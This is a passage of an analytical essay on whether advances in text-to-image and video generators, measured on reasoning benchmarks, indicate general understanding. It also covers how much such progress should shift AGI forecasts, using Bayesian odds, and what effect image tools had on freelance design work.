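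Bagel, whose design is public, combines a language model and a diffusion model in one transformer and can write out its reasoning before it draws. *T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested it and 13 other models on 800 prompts that a model can't satisfy by drawing the words literally. For "a trampoline with an iron ball on it", the picture should show the surface sagging. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 did better than the open models, and Sun and colleagues found that combining understanding and generation in one model helped. A language model wrote the grading questions and a vision-language model answered them. The grades followed people's ratings more closely than CLIP scores did.

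This design is new compared with DALL-E 2 and Imagen, but it is partly a return to the first DALL-E, which also processed words and image tokens in a single transformer. OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their current image models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the design and how much from scale.

### Planning, checking and writing code

A simple way to plan a picture is to have a language model rewrite the prompt. If the prompt asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, the language model can work out and list the numbers, so the image model only has to draw them. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, the strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. For prompts with unstated calculations, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8. Another rewriting model, PromptEnhancer-32B, made almost no difference.

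On spatial prompts, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting. Working out an answer in words evidently helps when the calculation is the hard part, but not when the hard part is placing things correctly in the picture.

The companies now sell planning as a feature. In November 2026 OpenAI released Images 2.6, which lets developers set how much the model plans a scene before drawing it (Mediasat, *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs*, 2026). ChatGPT Images 2.0 generates several candidates and checks the result against the prompt, according to thehuman2ai's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with text generation and thinking* (2026). The method in *DraCo* starts with a low-resolution draft.

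How much checking helps depends on the checker's accuracy. Suppose 20% of the candidate pictures are right and the checker gives the correct verdict 68% of the time, about as often as Hu and colleagues' grader agreed with people when it only answered questions. Then about 35% of the pictures that pass will be right. If the checker is correct 91.5% of the time, as their grader was after marking the objects, about 73% will be. Extra candidates and checks use more computation for each picture, so they are a form of scale. But the loop that draws, checks and tries again, which Alexander had expected in 2025, is an addition to the design.

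Hu and colleagues also tried two language models that draw by writing code. Each model wrote a web page containing a program that produced the picture. A program can draw exactly 23 dice by repeating an instruction 23 times, and can place each one at exact coordinates. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.5 this way, well above any of the image models, although GPT-4.1 rated its pictures less attractive than GPT-Image-2.5's (4.61 against 5.51 on a ten-point scale). The approach resembles WordsEye, the 2001 program that arranged ready-made objects by explicit rules, except that a language model now writes the rules for each picture.

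### Which diagnosis from 2022 looks better?

Those who share Gwern's view can point out that better captions and stronger language models brought most of the early gains, without a separate step for analysing grammar. Failures of simple binding went from frequent to occasional. After testing DALL-E 3 and Gemini on the horse and the astronaut, Marcus wrote that there had been progress in some ways but not on compositionality. That was too strong, since agreement for *on* more than doubled between DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 in Fu and colleagues' results.

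Marcus has better support for his narrower claim that the same kinds of failure keep recurring. DALL-E 3 did worse on reversed prompts, Imagen 4 failed on the horse prompt three years after the original Imagen, and the newest models are still weak at positions and counts. In the same test of Gemini, the model produced one correct picture out of three only after several rounds of rewording. Marcus concluded, as he had in 2022, that the model could draw the scene but did not reliably understand the request.

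There is little public evidence that size alone fixes the hard cases. Among the open models in *GenOlympiad*, the versions of Sana with 0.6, 1.6 and 4.8 billion parameters had strict scores of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.0, and the versions of FLUX.2 klein with 4 and 9 billion parameters both scored 2.9. These results don't support the idea that making an image model several times larger is enough. However, all of these models are small by current standards, and scores this close to zero could hide a real improvement on easier prompts.

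Both sides can claim GPT-6 Astra's result. Gwern's side can point out that a language model produced the more accurate pictures without a hand-built grammar, while Marcus's side can credit the accuracy to code, the kind of explicit symbol manipulation he had recommended. Even with code, Astra met every condition on only 26.7% of the spatial prompts. A program places each object exactly at the coordinates it is given, but the language model still has to choose the right ones.

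## Does skill at making images go with general understanding?

GPT-6 Astra, a language model, wrote code that drew more accurate pictures than any of the image models did, so general ability can bring skill at making images. The evidence that skill at making images brings general ability is weaker. Learning to make images teaches a model a good deal about objects and distances, but that knowledge often fails in unfamiliar situations. Nobody seems to have measured whether image skill and general ability have risen together.

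### What does a system need to know to draw?

When noise hides most of a street scene, a diffusion model will estimate the clean picture better if it represents where the sun is, and so which way shadows should fall. Training on enough scenes might therefore lead it to represent the world they depict. This is one way to make sense of Dhariwal's claim that connecting vision and language is a step toward general AI.

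*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) begins with a line from the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman's line means that understanding requires the ability to create. The argument about image models depends on the converse, that anything able to create must also understand, so the quotation does not support it.

Sceptics reply that a model only has to learn how pictures usually look. In photographs of streets, shadows tend to fall on the same side of every lamp-post, and a model can reproduce that pattern without representing the sun. Both accounts predict a convincing picture of an ordinary street. They differ about what happens when the model is given a scene unlike its training data, or has to use its knowledge for something other than drawing.

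### Making pictures and interpreting them

West and colleagues compared how well AI systems make pictures with how well they interpret them. Midjourney drew four pictures for each of 100 prompts from each of four collections, and people judged whether the pictures showed the scene described. Then people and recognition models, including OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, chose which of two pictures matched a prompt. In the harder version of this test, the wrong picture was a failed attempt at the same prompt.

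| Task | COCO | PaintSkill | T2I-CompBench | DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney draws the scene (four tries) | 85.0% | 80.4% | 71.2% | 62.6% |
| People choose a picture | 92.9% | 99.3% | 97.0% | 100% |
| OpenCLIP chooses a picture | 81.7% | 85.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| People choose, harder version | 85.7% | 98.6% | 94.0% | 100% |
| OpenCLIP chooses, harder version | 63.5% | 70.8% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

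Random guessing would score 50% on the choosing task, so OpenCLIP did rather badly on the harder version. The team also asked 1,871 simple questions about Midjourney's pictures. People answered 96% to 98% of them correctly, depending on the collection. The largest version of BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, scored 85% to 91%, and Google's chatbot Bard scored 56% to 74%.

West and colleagues concluded that AI systems can be better at generating than at understanding, whereas in people understanding usually comes first. Their experiment doesn't quite show this for images, because Midjourney generated the images and other systems interpreted them. OpenCLIP's mistakes aren't evidence of what Midjourney represents. Clark and Jaini's caption test is more relevant because they tested the image generators themselves.

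The team also didn't ask anyone to draw. It assumed that an average person couldn't match Midjourney's style, which is surely true, but the scores in the table measure whether a picture fits the prompt. Most people could draw a black apple beside a green backpack, even if clumsily, and Midjourney failed on more than a third of the DrawBench prompts even with four tries.

The language half of the study is a better test of the general idea because it used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both to produce answers and to choose among them. On 10 of 13 tasks, at least one of the models beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at picking the right answer from a list. When choosing a summary, GPT-4 was right every time if the alternatives were irrelevant, but only 19% of the time if they were subtly wrong. GPT-4 had written those subtly wrong summaries and people had written the right ones, so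 it may partly have been choosing its own style.

### What can a video generator do besides make videos?

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave Google's video generator, Veo 3, tasks it had not been trained to do. Each task consisted of a picture, such as a maze, and an instruction, such as to slide the red circle along the white path to the green one. Veo 3's output was an eight-second video that continued from the picture and served as its answer.

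The team generated 12 videos for each of 62 tasks and judged the results themselves. Veo 3 had at least some success at a wide range of tasks, including removing blur, showing which objects float and fitting shapes into holes. It failed at others, such as showing how to fold laundry or get a sofa through a small door.

Seven further tasks had proper scores. With ten attempts per problem, Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5-by-5 grid, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced about five months earlier. It extracted the right number of animals from a picture in up to 93% of cases, while Veo 2 did about as well as chance. It scored 0.77 for tracing edges, compared with 0.90 for a specialist program. It handled changes of colour and size in visual analogies, but did worse than guessing when the answer required rotating or reflecting an object, so it was making the same kind of mistake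 repeatedly.

Allowing ten attempts is generous. If every maze were equally hard, a 78% success rate over ten attempts would mean that about 14% of Veo 3's single attempts succeeded, compared with 1.5% of Veo 2's. So Veo 3 was much better than Veo 2 but still usually failed on a single attempt.

A language model also rewrites the prompt before Veo 3 sees it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes or the symmetry puzzles from the picture, which suggests that the video generator helped solve them. When Gemini received the mazes as text, it did better than Veo 3 on small ones and worse on 9-by-9 ones.

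These results are evidence that making pictures is a less narrow skill than playing chess, because a chess program can't also trace edges and count animals. But nearly all the tasks are visual, and a system could do them all well without being able to understand a contract or plan a budget.

### Physical laws or familiar cases?

A video generator that had learned the laws of motion would get unfamiliar situations right too. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* using a simulator, which let them control exactly what a model had seen. They generated videos of plain two-dimensional shapes moving and colliding according to laws such as inertia and the conservation of energy. They then trained video models of increasing size on these videos and tested the models on familiar situations, new combinations of familiar elements, and situations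 with values outside the training range.

The models did well on familiar situations but poorly outside the training range, where they imitated the closest training example instead of applying a rule. Kang and colleagues found that colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, speed and then shape. A blue ball would therefore tend to move like a blue square from the training videos, even if a red ball was the better guide. The researchers concluded that scale alone was not enough for video models to discover physical laws.

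The use of a simulator makes this the clearest evidence for the sceptical account, but it also limits how widely the result applies. Models trained only on flat shapes have far less variety to learn from than Veo 3, and more variety might lead a model to rely less on individual cases and more on general rules.

Tests of models trained on ordinary video support the same conclusion, but less clearly. *Principia* (2026) describes generated videos in which an extra ball appears during a fall, or two blocks on springs travel similar distances despite having different masses. However, one generator correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling faster than a hollow one. *Apple-π* (2026) finds that video models do worse when one physical law takes over from another than when a single law applies, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones. Models that combine interpreting with generating also did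 worse on real scenes, but scored higher overall.

It is easy to overestimate a model's understanding from its output. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a video shows an apple falling, the model may represent gravity or may just be following a prompt that mentioned a fall. Failures can also be hard to interpret. In *PhysWeep* (2026), the open model LTX-Video made 110 clips of pendulums swinging at rates outside the main range, and only one passed the screening. That left too few usable clips to tell whether the model was copying familiar pendulums or couldn't draw a working one.

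### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for many years, agrees that machines should learn by watching the world. According to *A Survey* (2025), he stresses that people build their internal models of the world through visual experience. But he objects to making machines predict every pixel. Nobody can forecast how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and for most purposes it doesn't matter. A model that has to produce every leaf will use much of its capacity doing so. LeCun would instead have the model predict an abstract representation of the scene that leaves out unpredictable details.

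Suppose a white ball reaches a fork and is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left path will be white (1) half the time and black (0) the other half. A model that minimises its average squared error does best by predicting 0.5, which gives an expected error of 0.25. Predicting either black or white gives an expected error of 0.5. The model therefore draws a grey ball on both paths, even though the real ball is white and takes only one.

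Diffusion models mostly avoid blurry images because they sample one possible picture instead of averaging all of them. They still have to draw details such as leaves, so the objection that this is wasteful still applies.

The best answer to LeCun is an experiment by Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026). In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, they trained Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro a little further, mixing a small amount of data from vision tasks into its usual training data. The resulting model, Vision Banana, outputs its answers as images. When prompted to mark the skateboard in pure yellow, it colours in the skateboard, and a program reads off the yellow pixels.

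It reports distances as colours too. An object d metres away gets a position on a colour scale that runs from black (0) to white (1):

position = 1 − 1/(1 + d/10)²

The scale converts one metre to 0.17, ten metres to 0.75 and a hundred metres to 0.99, so it is most precise for nearby objects, where errors matter most. One of the researchers photographed a temple in Kyoto with a phone. The model estimated that a point in the scene was 13.71 metres away, compared with 12.87 metres on Google Maps.

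Vision Banana got 92.9% of distances about right, averaged over four standard datasets, compared with 91.8% for Depth Anything 3, a specialist system. It scored 69.9 at labelling every pixel of street scenes, compared with 65.2 for the specialist SAM 3. Neither had trained on the street-scene dataset, and a program trained on it scored 84.2. On a test of outlining individual objects, Vision Banana needed Gemini to determine whether the object was in the picture.

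Gabeur and colleagues grant that early attempts to learn vision by generating pictures lagged behind other methods, so LeCun's position fitted the evidence for a long time. Vision Banana shows that a model trained to produce pixels can be excellent at perception, but not that producing pixels taught it to perceive. Nano Banana Pro is built on Gemini, which also learned from text and from interpreting pictures, and the team had no version of the model without image-making for comparison. The model also costs far more to run than a specialist, which is roughly what LeCun would expect. And a model that can outline skateboards can't necessarily predict the consequences of an action, which is what he wants a world model for.

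### Training one model to draw and to interpret

In *OmniTaskonomy*, Ge, Qin and colleagues (2026) used the open model Bagel to make the comparison that Gabeur's team could not. They cut pictures into pieces, shuffled them, and had Bagel either draw the picture with its pieces in order or write down the order. After 100,000 examples of the drawing task, Bagel needed only 3,000 written examples to do about as well as a version trained on 10,000 written examples alone. For a second puzzle, about ordering views at different zoom levels, 1,000 written examples were enough.

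The benefit grew steadily with more examples only when training started with drawing. Mixing the two tasks from the beginning gave weaker or less stable gains, which may help explain why earlier studies found so little benefit.

Ge and colleagues then trained Bagel on 19 image-making tasks, one at a time, and tested each version on 9,444 questions about pictures. Learning to fill in missing regions improved its score at putting things in order by 7.2 percentage points. Learning to draw depth maps improved its judgments of distance by up to 3.8 points, and learning to mark where objects are improved its counting by 2.5 points. None of the tasks improved its reading of text in pictures. Of the 19 skills with enough questions to judge, only five improved significantly with any task.

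Nineteen tasks and 19 skills make 361 comparisons, of which about 18 would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Chance does not explain the gains in counting, distance and ordering, because 11 or 12 different tasks produced each of them. The 1.2-point gain in recognising categories could more easily be luck. The tasks also mostly involved turning one picture into another, so they provide little evidence about whether learning to illustrate sentences helps a model understand anything.

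Learning to interpret pictures improves drawing, but learning to draw does not consistently improve interpretation, according to the controlled studies summarized in *UMM-JEPA* (2026), which tries training a model to predict representations, as LeCun recommends. In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), joint training improved interpretation and harmed drawing when both used the same parameters, but did the opposite when each had its own. Closely matched tasks, such as interpreting and drawing vector graphics, helped each other.

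A model can also learn to draw something it can't reliably describe. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites work on "modal aphasia", in which a model reproduces an image accurately but can't reliably recall its content in words. A person who can paint a film poster from memory can normally also say what is on it.

### What did Imagen take from text?

Imagen is the clearest early case of knowledge passing from language to pictures, because enlarging its text-only encoder, T5-XXL, made the pictures more accurate.

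A blog post from June 2022, *Imagen and Meaning*, connects this with Julian Michael's thought experiment about a deep-sea octopus that has never seen colour. The octopus has learned from text how all the colour words relate to one another, such as which are light, which are warm, and which lie between others. When it surfaces and sees a single colour, it can work out what the other words refer to. According to the post, Imagen is in a similar position. To draw a panda making latte art, with the panda doing the making, it uses a meaning of "make" that it learned partly from text and partly from captioned pictures.

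The comparison is fair, but the octopus needed one example and Imagen had hundreds of millions. T5-XXL may have contributed mainly grammar, such as who is making what, and the captioned pictures may have supplied nearly everything about how pandas and coffee look. A good test would be to remove a word from the captions but leave it in T5-XXL's training text. If Imagen could still draw what the word describes, the information would have come from text.

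Even on the cautious reading, training on text alone gave Imagen something useful for making images. Its pictures are therefore evidence about language models as much as about image models, and they give no reason to think that the image training improved anything except the images.

### Have image skill and general ability risen together?

No published study seems to have compared image-making skill with general understanding across the leading systems since 2022, and the usual measures of general ability would not reveal a link. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, and its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The Epoch Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index each combine many benchmarks, but these call for text or code, so a model could get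 much better at making images without improving on any of the three measures.

Laboratories that were strong in image generation were only sometimes strong in language. OpenAI and Google led in both in 2022, and both companies were still among the leaders in 2026. But Midjourney made some of the best-looking pictures of 2022 and 2023 without a leading language model, and Anthropic became one of the strongest developers of language models without offering a comparable image generator. When West and colleagues chose their systems in 2023, the best systems for making images were usually separate from the best for interpreting them.

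Prompt alignment may track language ability more closely than image quality does. DALL-E 3, from the company that made GPT-4, did better than Midjourney in Surge AI's test for the bet, and GPT-6 Astra's pictures were more accurate than GPT-Image-2.5's but less attractive. Two comparisons are weak evidence, though, and the systems differed in many other ways.

A full set of scores would still be hard to interpret. Image models and language models have both improved every year since 2022, so their scores would rise together even if neither had any effect on the other. Checking whether the systems that improved more than usual in one also improved more than usual in the other would be more informative. Companies also now build image generation into their language models, so a better language model can raise both scores by itself. To separate the effects, a developer would have to train two large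 models that differed only in whether they learned to make images, then compare their reasoning. Ge and colleagues did something similar, but only for questions about pictures and with a much smaller model than the leading ones.

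## How much should image quality move a forecast of general AI?

The image models of 2022 justified only a slightly earlier forecast of general AI. If someone had given it a 20% chance of arriving by some date, raising that to between 22% and 25% seems about right, though the range is a judgment. A much larger increase would need an argument that such pictures were far less likely if general AI was still far off than if it was near.

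### Bayes' rule in odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update when a result E is more likely if general AI is near (arriving by a chosen date) than if it is far. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds of near after E = odds of near before E × P(E | near) / P(E | far)

Statisticians call the last fraction the likelihood ratio.

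In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, so her odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. She thinks pictures as good as DALL-E 2's had a 50% chance of appearing by mid-2022 if general AI will arrive by that date, and a 40% chance if it won't. She multiplies her odds by the ratio of these chances, 1.25, which raises them to 0.31 and her probability to about 24%. If she had thought the chances were 80% and 40%, the ratio would be 2 and her probability would rise to 33%. She would need a ratio of 4 to reach 50%.

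The likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by P(E | far), because P(E | near) can't exceed 1. A forecaster who thought good pictures had a 60% chance of appearing by 2022 even if general AI was far off can't justify a ratio above 1.67, which would raise her probability that it is near from 20% to about 29%. Many people who had seen GLIDE in December 2021 should have put the chance of good pictures above 60% even in the far case.

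If the pictures had not appeared, her original chances of 50% and 40% would have given a ratio of 50/60, and her probability would have fallen to about 17%.

### Counting one surprise three times

DALL-E 2, Imagen and Parti appeared within three months, but their results were clearly not independent given each hypothesis, because OpenAI and Google used similar data and built on much of the same published research. If they had been independent, three likelihood ratios of 1.25 would multiply to 1.95 and raise a 20% probability to 33%.

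After DALL-E 2, the forecaster should ask how likely Imagen was *given that DALL-E 2 already existed*. Once one company had shown that the approach worked, a rival with similar resources would probably produce something comparable whether general AI was near or far. Suppose she puts the chance at 95% if it was near and 93% if it was far. The ratio for Imagen is then only 1.02. If Parti's ratio is the same, the combined ratio for the three systems is about 1.30, which raises her forecast to about 25%.

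Perhaps Parti should move a forecast a little more than Imagen because it wasn't a diffusion model, but the first DALL-E had already shown that an autoregressive model could generate images from text.

A forecaster can also double count evidence that arrives years apart. Suppose the forecaster had already raised her probability in 2020, when GPT-3 convinced her that bigger networks would keep getting better at many things. Her 20% then already assumes that image models would improve too. If she now thinks that good pictures had a 90% chance in the near world and an 80% chance in the far one, DALL-E 2 should raise her probability only from 20% to 22%.

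### Reasons to think the ratio was large

One argument for changing the forecast substantially is that a general method had worked in a new medium. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that GPT-3, Chinchilla (a DeepMind language model) and the multi-task agent Gato all used the transformer, which also supplied input to the diffusion models in DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

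This argument has some force, because general AI would probably take longer if each skill needed its own invention. But OpenAI had already shown a transformer drawing pictures in January 2021, so the argument supports an update then more than in April 2022. Drawing also suits the method unusually well, because the web supplies hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and the training program can score every attempt immediately. Nobody has that many records of people running a laboratory for a year, with a quick way to score each decision. The method could therefore be slow to reach jobs like that, even if it works wherever data is plentiful.

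Imagen's improvement with a larger text-only encoder is more distinctive evidence, because one would hope to see it if language models were on the way to general AI. But a forecaster who already believed they were has less to learn from it, and Parti benefited only marginally from a pretrained encoder. The result deserves a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1, but it should replace part of the update on language models rather than add to it.

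Parti's errors shrank as it grew, but this is weaker evidence about general AI than it may seem. Gwern expected image models to improve with size, but a sceptic could expect the same and still think that general AI needs a new idea. Seeing an improvement that both would expect barely changes the odds. Finding an ability that sceptics had said no amount of scale would produce would be more informative. Correct lettering was a small step in that direction, but Parti still gave properties to the wrong objects at 20 billion parameters.

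A forecaster who mistakenly expected creative work to be among the last to be automated should trust her ranking of easy and hard tasks less than before. Her median date for general AI need not move earlier, but she should be less certain of it, and that alone can raise the probability of an early date.

Suppose a forecaster's dates for general AI follow a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 12 years. She gives it a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 5% chance of arriving after 2070. If she becomes less confident and widens the standard deviation to 18 years, those chances rise to 29% and 13%. If she quotes only the 29%, she will appear to have become convinced that general AI is coming soon, when she has mainly become less sure. This loss of confidence is the most persuasive reason for a large change in the probability of an early date, but it applies only to people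 who had made firm predictions about the order in which AI capabilities would arrive.

### Reasons to think it was small

Many different pictures satisfy the same prompt, so most errors in drawing do little harm. A picture can still be good if a tree in the background leans the wrong way, but a computer program with one wrong character may not run at all, and one false step invalidates a proof. Vitor's complaint that language models did well only on vague requests may apply here too. If so, drawing is one of the first things we would expect a system with a shallow grasp of the world to do well, and the pictures should be almost as likely if general AI is far off as if it is near.

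The argument is weaker for strict prompts, since nobody can interpret "ten red apples" as eleven. But the 2022 models did badly on those prompts, so the successes that impressed people came on looser ones, where errors mattered less.

Image models also benefit from how quickly a person can pick the best picture. If one attempt in ten is good, a user needs ten attempts on average, and looking through ten pictures at two seconds each takes 20 seconds. A lawyer who needed half an hour to check each draft of a contract would spend five hours finding a good one, and might have written it faster herself. So a contract-writing model could be useless at a success rate that is high enough for an image model. Generating many attempts and keeping the best can still work in some other fields, such as formal proofs and code, where a program can check a proof or run tests in seconds.

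A third argument is that the image models were small beside the language models of the time, so they were weak evidence about the frontier of AI. The comparison is more complicated than this argument suggests. The figures below are estimates of training compute from the research organisation Epoch AI. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

| System | Kind | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
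|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Image | 7.6 billion | 1.5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | Language | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| DALL-E 2 | Image | about 5.5 billion | 3.4 × 10²³ |
| Parti | Image | 20 billion | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | Language | 70 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Language | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

(The parameter count for Imagen includes its text encoder. The one for DALL-E 2 covers the prior, the decoder and the upsamplers, but not CLIP.)

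All three image models were small in parameter count. PaLM, the language model that Google announced in the same week as DALL-E 2, had 27 times as many parameters as Parti and about 100 times as many as DALL-E 2. But only Imagen was clearly small in training compute. DALL-E 2 used slightly more compute than GPT-3, and Parti used nearly as much as Chinchilla. PaLM used about five times as much as Parti and seven times as much as DALL-E 2, but it also used about eight times as much as GPT-3, so GPT-3 would also count as small compared with PaLM.

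The two measures differ because a language model uses each parameter roughly once per token, while an image-generating network can reuse the same parameters at many positions. A model with few parameters can therefore take a lot of compute to train. Imagen's figure may also leave out the earlier training of its text encoder, which would understate the compute used for the whole system.

It isn't clear which way the image models' small size should move a forecast. If drawing takes little computation, it was probably always an easy task, and success at it is weak evidence about harder ones. But succeeding with so little computation also leaves developers plenty of room to build larger models. Someone who thinks general AI needs a certain amount of computation, as Cotra's 2020 model assumed, learns very little from either point, because the image models didn't raise the largest amount anyone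 had used. Epoch AI's later *Tracking large-scale AI models* suggests that several of the diffusion models behind image and video products may since have come near that frontier.

In my view, the argument from untested abilities is the most important of the four, but it is best made without reference to size. An image model takes one instruction and produces one result. It doesn't have to make a plan, notice that the plan has failed, and try another the next day. It also doesn't have to be right every time. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, without noticing its mistakes, it will finish the job correctly only about 37% of the time. A person can still use an image model that fails on far more than 1% of prompts.

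If the near and far worlds differ mostly in how soon machines learn to do long jobs reliably, good pictures are about equally likely in both, and the ratio is close to 1. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of general methods for learning from data could put the ratio at 1.5. A combined ratio of 1.1 to 1.3 for the three systems seems reasonable if we give both views some weight and allow for how much was known by the end of 2021. That would raise a 20% probability of the near world to between 22% and 25%.

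### How much should the mistakes have counted?

The mixed-up colours are also evidence, and the same rule applies to them. Suppose a forecaster thought that, given the good pictures, these binding errors had a 75% chance of appearing if general AI was near and a 90% chance if it was far. The ratio would be 0.83. Multiplying it by the ratio of 1.25 for the pictures gives 1.04, which raises her forecast from 20% to 21%. On these assumptions, the errors cancel nearly all of the update from the pictures.

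However, 75% may be too low. Part of the problem was probably CLIP, a component that engineers could replace, and a fault of that kind was quite likely in both worlds. But the similar errors in Imagen and Parti justify a somewhat lower ratio. A ratio of about 0.9 for all the binding errors together would account for both points, and would cut a ratio of 1.25 to about 1.13.

How much the mistakes matter also depends on the arrival date in question. It would be rather surprising for the leading image models of 2022 to mix up the properties of two cubes if general AI were going to arrive in 2024, but not if it were going to arrive in 2045. Binding errors should therefore have lowered the probability of general AI mainly for the next few years, with little effect on forecasts whose median was decades away.

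Forecasters who moved their date for general AI later because image models made mistakes also had to move it earlier when those mistakes went away. Otherwise, their forecast could only move later as critics found new flaws, however close general AI was. Enthusiasts can make the opposite error by moving their forecast earlier with every announcement and ignoring what each new system still can't do.

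But fixing a fault may also be weak evidence. Alexander made this point against his own side with ELIZA, an early chatbot. ELIZA doesn't keep track of the conversation, so if a user types "Hello" after an hour, it greets the user as if they had just met. A developer could fix that without giving ELIZA anything like human intelligence. If the fix is such weak evidence, the fault was weak evidence too. Errors that persist after developers have tried several different remedies deserve more weight, because they are harder to blame on a single faulty component.

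### What were the forecasts about?

On 12 April 2022, Leong reported in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) that the best-known public forecast for the first general AI, on the forecasting site Metaculus, had dropped by six years, to 2036. Alexander wrote in *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that it had reached 2033 within a week, and called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

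The question did not ask for pictures, at least in its early wording. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* required a single system that could do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
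- do as well on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college admissions test, as a student at the 75th percentile, working from images of the exam pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

None of the four tests requires a system to make images, though two require it to interpret them. DALL-E 2 didn't by itself bring any of them closer to being passed, but it could still count as indirect evidence through the methods it shared with other systems.

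Metaculus later called this question "weakly general AI". Ryan Carey, commenting on Leong's post, warned that the tests were already almost solved and that passing them would not be enough to automate all human work. One forecaster had mainly doubted that anybody would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. When DeepMind presented Gato, which did both, that forecaster moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026. Gato used about a quarter as much training compute as Imagen, by Epoch AI's figures, yet it was much better evidence on this question.

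Metaculus also has a stricter question. According to a later copy of its criteria on Longterm Wiki, it includes a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can exchange text, images and audio. Image generation might help there, since a judge could ask the machine to draw something. But the machine would also have to converse convincingly for two hours and meet a separate robotics requirement, and those look like the harder parts.

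Even for the weaker question, DALL-E 2 was only one possible explanation for the drop. Alexander noted that PaLM and the Chinchilla paper had appeared at about the same time. The Chinchilla paper argued that developers had been training language models inefficiently and could get better results from the same computation. He doubted that the three together were bigger news than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E, and found it odd that they had halved the forecast time remaining when he could think of four or five equally exciting results from the past decade.

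A rough calculation shows how strong the evidence needed to be. If forecasters had given weakly general AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2033 before the news, moving the median to 2033 would have meant raising that chance to 50%, which takes a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla had been independent and equally important, each would have needed a ratio of about 1.3. They weren't independent, since all three reflected the progress of large neural networks, and they weren't equally important, since PaLM and Chinchilla were much closer to the four tests than DALL-E 2 was.

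Part of the drop may have come from new forecasters joining. A commenter under Leong's post counted 284 forecasters a month earlier and 354 in April. If all 70 newcomers had expected an early date, they could have moved a simple median to the point where only 38% of the original group's forecasts were earlier, without anyone in that group changing their mind. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which would have increased the effect.

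Alexander also worried about a possible information cascade among Metaculus forecasters, in which people change their forecasts because others have changed theirs. Many of these forecasters read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had just published a very pessimistic post. In a cascade, a community counts the same evidence more than once. If ten people each shorten their forecasts after seeing DALL-E 2, and an eleventh shortens hers both because of DALL-E 2 and because the ten did, she has counted the same pictures twice.

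The forecast date had also been unstable before. Another commenter recalled that it was 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021. It is hard to think of any bad news for AI in those fourteen months that would justify a 15-year delay. A commenter on a later forum post, *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, placed the start of the decline in December 2021, four months before DALL-E 2, and couldn't identify the cause.

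By October 2025, the estimated date for weakly general AI was October 2027, according to the question page *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). In July 2026, it was August 2028. So the forecasters who switched to earlier dates in April 2022 moved in the same direction as the community later did. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, and they were far more relevant to the question's four tests than any generated image was.

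### Transformative AI and the market for pictures

Forecasts of transformative AI concern its effect on the economy, so the work that image models took from people is more relevant than the quality of the pictures. The best evidence comes from websites where clients hire freelancers for short jobs, because those clients can change their habits within weeks, while a company with salaried designers might take years.

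Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who offered design, image and art services with people in less affected occupations, before and after the release of DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Relative to the second group, the image workers got 2.1% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less after the release. Freelancers in the study earned about $200 a month from the site on average, so the loss was roughly $10 a month.

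The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, but not a decline that affects only designers. The data began just three months before April 2022, the release date Hui and colleagues give for both systems in their introduction, which leaves little time to check whether design work was already falling behind. But most people couldn't use either system until July.

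Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that the declines kept growing over the six to eight months of available data, and that experienced, highly rated freelancers lost more than others. It suggests that AI tools let weaker freelancers produce work of similar quality, so clients see less reason to pay for a good reputation.

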